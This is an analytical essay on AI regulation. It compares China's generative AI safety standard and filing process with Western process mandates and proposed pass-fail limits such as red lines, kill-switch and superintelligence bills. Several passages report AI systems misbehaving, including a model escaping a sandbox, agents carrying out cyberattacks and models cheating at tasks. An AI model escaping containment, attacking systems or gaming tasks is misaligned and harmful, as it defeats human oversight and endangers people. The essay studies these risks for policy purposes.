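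Some developers would prefer regulators to concentrate on the model's answers. Bit Wise quotes an April 2024 article in which Alibaba asked for fewer controls on training data, apart from protections for national security, personal information and trade secrets. Alibaba suggested dealing with the remaining risks mainly through limits on output and remedies afterwards. The standard has kept controls on both training data and output.

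### Checks on documents and procedures

Appendix B sets out 22 assessments, only three of which depend on a percentage: the choice of data sources, the filtering of training data and the safety of the model's output. Even for data sources, the assessor reviews at least 10 percent of the company's own sampling records instead of sampling the data again, and checks whether the company acted correctly when a source exceeded 5 percent.

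Most of the other assessments consist largely of reading documents. The assessor checks, for instance, whether the company:

- trained and examined its annotators, the people who label training data, and kept records of the training;
- audited its software for vulnerabilities and searched the model for backdoors, hidden triggers that change its behaviour;
- has a plan for emergencies and keeps records of how it handled security problems;
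- carried out a new safety assessment after each important update of the model.

Several assessments involve more than reviewing documents. An assessor interviews the person responsible for intellectual property and the staff who monitor the chatbot's answers to find out whether they understand their jobs. The assessor also tries the complaint channels and checks that users can stop the company from training on what they type. For personal information, the assessor samples at least 1,000 items, or a tenth of the data known to contain such information, and confirms that the company had the required consent or other legal basis for every one. One missing consent is enough to fail, so this requirement is stricter in form than the 90 percent rule, although it concerns the company's records and not the model's behaviour.

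These are process mandates like those in the European Union and the United States, but the Chinese ones are often more specific about what the process must include. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to internal governance, whereas the Chinese standard lists the subjects that annotator training must cover and forbids the same person from both labeling and reviewing data in one task. Other parts of the Chinese standard are as open-ended as the Western texts. For example, a company whose chatbot gives medical or financial information must have protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk", but the standard does not define which measures are enough.

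To pass an assessment, a company must obtain every result that Appendix B lists for that assessment, apart from three optional items. The output assessment covers both scores and paperwork. A chatbot could give acceptable answers 97 percent of the time and have an excellent record on refusals, but the company would still fail if its internal rules didn't cover labelling AI-generated images.

### Legal force

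The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Bit Wise explained, when this one was still a draft, that recommended standards are not legally binding but may become binding in practice.

The numbers also differ in status within the standard. The main text contains the 90 percent rate for output and the 5 percent limit for data sources. The sample sizes, the two refusal rates and the 96 and 98 percent rates for training data appear only in Appendix B, which is labeled "for reference". Appendix A has the same label, even though nobody can calculate the 90 percent rate without its list of risks. So on paper, a company that refused 93 percent of the questions it should refuse would have departed from a reference method for applying a recommended standard.

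The binding law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but it doesn't explain how to do the assessment. When TC260-003 came out in early 2024, Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* called the assessment process and criteria ambiguous. It described TC260-003 as legally unenforceable but still significant, because it was the only official text with any detail on the assessment and regulators could use it to judge services. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, also described TC260-003 as setting the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The national standard has the same function, since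 its introduction links it to filing, testing and evaluation.

This indirect route leaves the consequence of a failed test uncertain. Under TC260-003, a provider reported whether it conformed to each provision and, if it did not, explained why. It could also show that a different measure achieved the same safety effect, or describe what it had done so far and how it planned to meet the requirement later. The report could conclude that the provider had met the requirements "partially". When a provider did its own assessment, the people responsible for the company, the safety work and the legal review had to sign the report. A provider whose chatbot scored 88 percent therefore had to explain the shortfall in its report, but the document did not provide for an automatic ban.

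The 2025 standard contains no such procedure for explanations. Each assessment in Appendix B ends in "compliant" or "non-compliant". The standard does not specify what the authorities should do with a company that fails one, so the officials who handle filings decide.

CSET writes in the preface to its translation that it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

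### How filing works in practice

Before it launches the chatbot, the company normally makes two filings: an algorithm filing with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and a generative AI filing with the regulator's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe this "dual filing" requirement in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

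The fullest description of the second filing is Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on conversations between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The algorithm filing was largely a formality, but the generative AI filing was much harder. A company submitted its own safety assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also created accounts so the provincial authorities could test the model before release.

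If the officials disliked the results, the company retrained the model and the officials tested it again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust its model and try again. Some companies might stay in that cycle for a long time.

The authorities have not published the questions they ask models in these tests. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the tests would focus on content security, meaning the control of politically and socially unacceptable output. Some lawyers believed the CAC had contracted the testing out to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents to Beijing, and practice may have varied between provinces.

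The company in the example therefore faces two examinations. It conducts the first itself, with a published pass mark of 90 percent. The standard allows outside assessors, but Bit Wise cites industry insiders who say almost no company had hired one by 2024. The state conducts the second examination, and neither its questions nor its pass mark is public. In Bit Wise's reading, a company must meet the published standard, but doing so does not guarantee permission.

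Officials may also ask for more than the published numbers. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a technology company, for the claim that provincial offices often demand higher scores. NetEase recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the output test instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a commercial reason to recommend caution. But a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave even larger question counts. According to people familiar with the matter, the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

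Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. If officials can test a model before release and keep it offline until they approve of its answers, the provider needs their permission, even if the procedure is called registration. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, compares the approach to dictating a dish's ingredients and then tasting it before it is served.

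Most of this evidence dates from 2024, before the national standard took effect, and the procedures were already changing then. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough examination for high-risk models.

The number of filings has grown since. Bit Wise gives the regulator's count as 190 models by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 services by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 that completed the process in September and October. One can't tell from these totals how difficult the examination is, because the government publishes only the successful filings.

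An application that directly uses a model already on file, for example through a programming interface, has a simpler route. Its provider registers with the local office of the CAC, so one filed model can support many products. By the same date, 955 applications had registered. Every application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

### China's separate work on severe risks

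Chinese institutions do address the dangers that Appendix A leaves out, but mostly in other documents. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among many other risks. On loss of control, NDTV's *Explained* reports that the first version, from 2024, already covered the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, and that the second added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence would come first.

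The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer describe a rubric for sorting and grading risks, which sector regulators are supposed to adapt. A regulator could use the grades to decide how strictly to treat a system, but they are not scores that a model must reach.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, does use thresholds. Its approach builds on *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed a "red line" for extreme risks and a "yellow line" as an early warning that a model's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. A model would need only basic testing until it crossed the yellow line, after which the developer would need more rigorous assurance and safety measures.

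*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the idea to models available in mid-2025 across seven areas of risk. A model was in the green, yellow or red zone for each area, depending on which lines it had crossed. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or for uncontrolled AI research and development. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

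The results are too old to be much of a guide to current models. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot's model Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In legal terms, the laboratory's lines resemble the risk tiers in Western developers' frameworks. Researchers chose the lines, and the Chinese output standard does not refer to them.

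Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, has also helped write a framework of this type, together with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A refusal rate measured before release is less reassuring for such a model, because a later user can retrain it to stop refusing.

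The state's own newer rules deal mainly with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, The Standard reports. This is a process mandate, and a proposed standard on how agents handle data also relies on controls. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) says the proposal would restrict what an agent can access and, where necessary, require two people to verify high-impact operations.

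Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for AI models to address problems including data leaks and false output. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposals for eight further standards on agents, including one on security testing. These standards mostly address near-term risks, such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, although some of the proposed measures would limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene.

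China has also begun work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that the authorities approved the project in late July. Unlike GB/T 45654-2025, a mandatory standard would bind companies directly. The drafters could use it to set a pass mark for an agent's behavior, such as a limit on how often it exceeds its permissions. None of the Chinese measures described here yet sets a binding score for a dangerous capability or loss of control.

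## The case for process mandates

Coglianese and Lazer base their case for process mandates on how much it would cost the government to measure a firm's effect on the public, and on how much firms differ from one another and change from year to year.

A performance standard works well where outcomes are easy to measure, as with car exhaust. Where firms work in similar ways with a stable technology, officials can study the industry once and prescribe a method. Where officials can neither measure the outcome nor find a method that suits every firm, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong reason to require firms to do the planning themselves.

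Meat inspection is one of their examples. Federal inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes. Laboratory tests can find microbes, but a plant may have to ship the meat before the results arrive, and a few samples can miss contamination that varies within a single lot. Chemical safety is even harder to measure, because no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles chemicals safely, and accidents are so rare that a clean record proves little.

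Coglianese and Lazer would let officials measure a proxy instead of the harm itself if the two correlate well, as when a regulator works out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. Their theory therefore supports a pass-fail criterion for AI if a model's test score closely tracks the harm the model goes on to do.

### Models with many functions

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that regulators can find such measures for general-purpose models. They imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could write a performance standard for that job. But if the restaurant also lets the model answer customers' questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone even though the model still takes orders well. They argue that a set of performance standards will be incomplete unless the regulator can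 list every problem in advance. Even for listed problems, checking compliance may be very difficult.

Some goals are also hard to express as a number. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese notes that standards bodies tend to ask for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable", which gives a regulator nothing to measure. Someone would still have to decide how safe an algorithm must be.

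Coglianese and Crum do accept fixed tests for AI that does a narrow job. For example, an AI-assisted brake should pass the same test as any other brake. They would also allow a few specific rules alongside a process mandate, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with crisis line information.

Their argument about a model's many functions works best against a pass mark meant to cover everything a general-purpose model might do. It is weaker against a pass mark for severe risks, because legislators have already chosen which dangers matter, and the EU Code names four and SB 53 three. For severe risks the larger obstacle is measurement, which makes a frontier developer more like the chemical plant than the restaurant. Weak elicitation can give a capable model a low score, and there is almost no record of AI catastrophes against which to check the results.

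Differences between firms also matter less here than they did in the older cases. The US workplace-safety agency's rule on chemical processes covered more than 25,000 facilities of many kinds, whereas the drafters of the EU Code's safety part had only 5 to 15 providers in mind. The remaining reason to mandate a process is that a testing method that suits this year's models may not suit next year's.

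### What developers know

A food-processing company knows which machine tends to fail and which step its staff tend to rush. An inspector who visits once a year could easily miss both. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can, and a process mandate lets the firm decide how to do it. They add that managers tend to consider rules they wrote themselves reasonable, which makes them more likely to follow those rules.

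They also explain why a firm might need a legal push to find and use information within its reach. Looking for hazards costs money, so a firm may not look if it expects to find nothing worth fixing. If required to look, it may discover changes that pay for themselves. Massachusetts relied on this idea when it made its toxics plans compulsory but left firms free to ignore them. In a 1997 study that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This figure is self-reported, so the true one may be lower.

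An AI developer has similar advantages. It can examine the training data, test versions that outsiders never see, and watch how customers use the finished model. But Coglianese and Crum observe that developers are often surprised by what their models can do, and that users have found some notable flaws before the companies did. The argument from knowledge is therefore that developers are in the best position to look for dangers, even though they don't yet know them all. Because users sometimes find flaws first, Coglianese and Crum want them to have a way to report problems to the developer.

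Having someone else review a company's plan can also help before an accident. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly, and the human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her. A reviewer can ask about dangers that no existing test covers, which is much of the advantage of a process mandate over a fixed score.

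### Evidence for later rules

Another argument for process mandates is that legislators don't yet know enough to write anything stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes a law that makes companies produce the missing information. Companies would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies would check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out this "trust but verify" approach in 2025.

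California adopted a process mandate after a stronger frontier AI bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for regulation based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. A state working group then wrote the California Report, and SB 53 followed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules. The final law instead has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, which gives lawmakers a regular opportunity to tighten the law.

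Early commentators valued SB 53 for the same reason. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) saw the law as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the belief that disclosure can provide information for future AI policy.

Suppose ten developers publish their danger thresholds and summaries of their assessments, and report serious incidents to the state. After a few years, officials might notice that most of the serious cyber incidents involved models that had scored above a certain level on a certain kind of test. They could then propose that level as a legal limit, citing the incidents as evidence that legislators would not have had in 2025.

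The plan depends on developers producing information that officials can compare. Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds and publishes only summaries, so two developers could both report a "moderate" cyber risk and mean different things. Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and say it will shape the state's risk management for years. Several people behind their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices. One author now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

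California is already considering stricter rules. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the panel wants the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards, and wants independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers of large systems would also have to show they can shut a model down in an emergency. SB 1047 contained a shutdown requirement, which critics called technically infeasible, and SB 53 left it out.

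The recommendations came less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, which is roughly the sequence that supporters of "trust but verify" had hoped for, but it is less clear that the law's reports led to them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Newsom convened the panel after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. Attacks on that scale might have led to new proposals without any disclosure law. The panel proposed broader incident reporting and shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so its members evidently thought the state was learning too little about incidents and learning it too late.

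### Results in other industries

The best-known test of process mandates outside AI is Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective*, which studied state programmes that required manufacturing plants to plan for preventing pollution. In data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of toxic chemicals that plants release, total pounds released fell by more at plants under these laws than at other plants. Plants under these laws were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical, instead of treating the waste afterwards. Plants report their own figures to the inventory, so some of the difference could reflect changes in reporting.

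*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reached a similar conclusion about a broader group of programmes, finding strong evidence that state pollution-prevention programmes can change how much facilities pollute. It estimated their effect on individual facilities using differences in when states adopted the programmes and how they designed them.

Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators began requiring safety plans. The effect of a plan can be hard to separate from that of other rules that apply at the same time. For instance, the Department of Agriculture combined the plans with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in its meat and poultry programme, so a fall in illness there would not show the effect of the plans alone.

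Scholars who favour the approach are cautious about these results. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that the evidence is less clear on whether the gains last, and that a firm's efforts may weaken over the years.

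The research shows that a duty to plan can change what firms do, but it supports such a duty less strongly for frontier AI than for chemical plants. Plants release chemicals every year and report the amounts in pounds, so researchers could compare plants with and without a planning law. They can't make the same comparison for AI catastrophes that have not happened.

### Who judges the plan, and who acts on it

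A process mandate needs a regulator who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and the food programmes show how difficult that can be. Three years after the Food and Drug Administration began requiring safety plans from fish processors, most processors still had plans that broke its rules. Its inspectors visited once a year and usually examined a single product line. In about half the cases that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork.

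The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, yet it also struggled to review the plants' plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a government audit that found the inspectors could judge whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan's design. The two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

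The firm's superior knowledge can make this worse. When an AI developer discovers a danger that outsiders are unlikely to find and that would be expensive to fix, its expertise is most valuable to the public, but the developer also has the most reason to leave the danger out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer recognise this problem in the food industry.

They use a simple model of the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain from carrying out its plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, E(*M*). Without any law, it plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and then carries out the plan if *M* is positive.

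In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a project that saves it $1 million. The expected value of what it finds, E(*M*), is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. A law that only makes firms follow their plans can therefore discourage planning. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases need a duty to plan as well as a duty to follow the plan, and SB 53 contains both.

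The penalties must also be large enough to give firms a reason to follow their plans. A firm that cares only about money will carry out its plan when doing so costs less than the expected penalty for ignoring it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million in delayed sales, and there is a one in ten chance that anyone would notice its absence. SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. The fine gives the developer little reason to install the safeguard, though it might still do so to protect its reputation, to avoid a lawsuit, or because its managers think it is right.

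Violators may also be unlikely to get caught. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Defenders of process mandates largely accept the objection, and Coglianese himself warns in The Regulatory Review that the requirements can decay into "rote paperwork exercises". They reply that the state should supervise the process more closely. Coglianese and Crum propose routine audits by government or outside firms, and emergency audits when a regulator learns of a possibly dangerous defect. They also want regulators to have enough money and highly skilled staff. For systems with a record of trouble, they suggest in their article on leashes that a regulator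 might have to approve the developer's plan.

Advance approval takes a lot of officials' time. Canada requires it for fish processors' plans, but the United States, which has fewer resources for the job, does not. Advance approval should be more manageable for frontier AI, because a regulator supervising 15 developers would not face the Department of Agriculture's backlog. The regulator would still need staff who could judge whether a developer's cyber tests were any good, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

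A regulator without such people would also struggle to write a good pass-fail criterion. Coglianese and Crum similarly argue that officials know too little about these models to set performance standards from outside. This is a strong reply, but judging plans takes more work than writing a criterion. Experts could design one test for the whole industry, perhaps with help from other governments, whereas someone has to judge each developer's plan separately, and again when it changes.

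Regulators can make plans easier to judge by being more specific about what belongs in them, but if they are too specific, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese and Lazer describe how the Food and Drug Administration compromised by combining general binding rules with detailed guidance, which firms could ignore if they showed that their own methods were as safe. The EU follows much the same pattern, combining a broad Article 55 with a voluntary Code.

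Auditors can supply expertise that the state lacks, but an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs would keep working with them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813, a recent law that creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*, bodies with government credentials that check AI systems against safety standards. His expert panel proposes that the state license these organisations and revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or technical competence. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel also asked California to consider letting state officials assign auditors to developers,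 so that developers could no longer choose their own.

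## The case for pass-fail criteria

Under today's process mandates, developers write their own danger thresholds, so even an auditor chosen by the state would check a developer against that developer's own threshold. Supporters of pass-fail criteria want the state to write the threshold.

### The Chinese reasons

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) says in its introduction that widespread use of generative AI has brought many new risks, which makes it "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines". It adds that the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation.

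A baseline here is a minimum for every provider. The binding law behind the standard requires measures such as "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable, which Bit Wise calls relatively abstract. Two provincial offices could interpret that wording differently. The 90 percent mark and the list of 31 risks give providers a target and the officials who handle their filings something to check, which matters more as filings pass a thousand.

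Another argument for a common pass mark is equal treatment, since a start-up needs the same 90 percent as Alibaba. The introduction doesn't mention this argument, which is weaker in practice because each provider writes its own questions and some provincial offices reportedly ask for higher scores. Some of the companies under test also helped to draft the standard. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the pass mark more practical, but may also have made it easier for them to reach.

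### Limits on harm, capability and score

A state worried about cyberattacks could limit any of three things.

- **Harm.** Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. They call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a *risk threshold*.
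- **Capability.** The law could forbid the release of a model that can break into a hospital network unaided, unless the developer has adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues call this a *capability threshold*.
- **Test score.** The law could require the model to fail at least 95 of 100 attempts to break into a particular simulated network.

Only the limit on the score is a complete pass-fail criterion. The other two become one when someone adds a test and a number.

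The public cares about harm, but harm is hard to measure because it depends on what a model can do, how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society defends itself. Capability is easier to assess, and a test score is easier still, though weak elicitation can make the score misleading. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a worse guide to risk than capability. They would use it to select models for closer examination, but never to decide whether a model is safe enough.

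### Why the state should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues imagine a company whose release of a model adds 0.01 percent to the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. The company earns the revenue, while people who never used the model bear most of the risk. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires judging how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. AI engineers have no special authority on these questions, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to answer them. They note that regulators can also consult the public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did on its safety goals.

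Some campaigners would give the public a more direct say. A draft U.S. Senate (2026) bill quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

Another argument for pass-fail criteria is that they can be set in advance. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk it has found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. A company can set its own limit, but it can also change that limit without anyone's consent, as it can in California.

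Competition makes such changes tempting. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if the technology outpaced its safeguards, but neither it nor other companies with similar pledges took meaningful steps to honour them. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival, whereas a legal limit would apply to both. On 23 September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A national limit would solve only part of the problem, since a rival abroad might not have to obey it.

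A badly written limit could even encourage companies to race. If the law restricts only the risk that a new model adds to what already exists, then once one company has released a model that helps hackers, a second can argue that its equally dangerous model adds nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to do so. Lawmakers would have to specify which models count as the baseline.

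A breach of a specific rule is also easier to prove. Under New York's dropped ban, the state would have had to argue about what "unreasonable" meant. If the law had required a score instead, the state could have presented the test records. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty.

Only limits on scores have this advantage. To enforce a limit on harm, a regulator would have to examine each company's risk estimate and perhaps produce its own, which Koessler and colleagues expect to take a lot of effort and expertise. The argument about who should decide therefore supports a limit on harm, while the argument about proof supports a limit on a score. A single limit has both advantages only if the score predicts the harm.

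Finally, a limit on the result leaves companies free to choose how to meet it. One developer might remove dangerous material from its training data, while another might restrict who can use the model. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which will work better, and each company has a reason to look for a cheaper method. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds could outlast rules that prescribe particular safeguards. A process mandate also lets the company choose its methods, but it usually lets the company choose the target as well. The Chinese standard allows less freedom than a pure limit on results would, because output filters don't count towards the score.

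Schuett and colleagues nevertheless recommended in 2024 that governments begin mainly with broad principles and make them more specific over time. They wrote that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable for anyone who contested their assumptions, which included that regulators have limited expertise, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The assumption about expertise looks weaker now, at least in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research that the UK's AI Security Institute has published on how models cheat at tasks. But the institute is not a regulator, and testing a model well takes different skills from deciding which score should keep it off the market.

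### Red lines and bills

The broadest appeal for fixed limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage. It asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on *red lines*, which it defines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 200 prominent people had signed it when it launched in September 2025, including 10 Nobel laureates as well as scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

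The number of signatories has since passed 300. They include Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the EU AI Act through the European Parliament. Evidently some of the people who wrote process mandates also want fixed limits. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

The organisers don't endorse any particular red line, but they give examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an inspector could enforce such a ban without testing a model. Others concern capability, such as a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. To apply that ban, someone would have to design a test of self-replication and decide what level of success counts as a violation. The organisers suggest that an international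 body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could develop auditing protocols and verify compliance.

Bills introduced in 2026 to ban superintelligence raise the same difficulty. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The American bill would ban any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

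With penalties like these, it matters how a court would recognise a banned system. Senator Sanders announced the legislation on the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that Astra already matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI could reply by listing the tasks Astra failed. Without an agreed set of tasks and a required score, the court would have to settle the dispute itself. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill was still in committee after the November 2026 elections.

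The British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel MP introduced, defines superintelligence partly by the harm it could do. It bans systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the human authorities.

Two other American proposals would give the government more control without banning a level of intelligence. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu,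 2026). A regulator could quite easily turn that duty into a pass-fail criterion by ordering a shutdown drill and setting a time limit.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill also from July, comes closer to a legal limit on harm. Licensed verification organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Developers would still write the risk thresholds in their own frameworks.

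This definition allows more risk when a model's expected benefits are larger. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $50 billion of benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. If the developer raised its benefit forecast to $500 billion, the model could pass with a chance of disaster of almost 50 percent. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster of, say, one in a thousand would rule out the model in both cases.

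| Proposal or rule | What it would limit | How it states the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Harm, as a guide to limits on capability | Preferably as a probability and a severity, with the values still to be chosen |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses of AI and capabilities | In words, with details left to experts and diplomats |
| Sanders and Casar | Capability | In words, by comparison with humans or by the power to disempower them |
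| UK superintelligence bill | Capability to cause a particular harm | In words |
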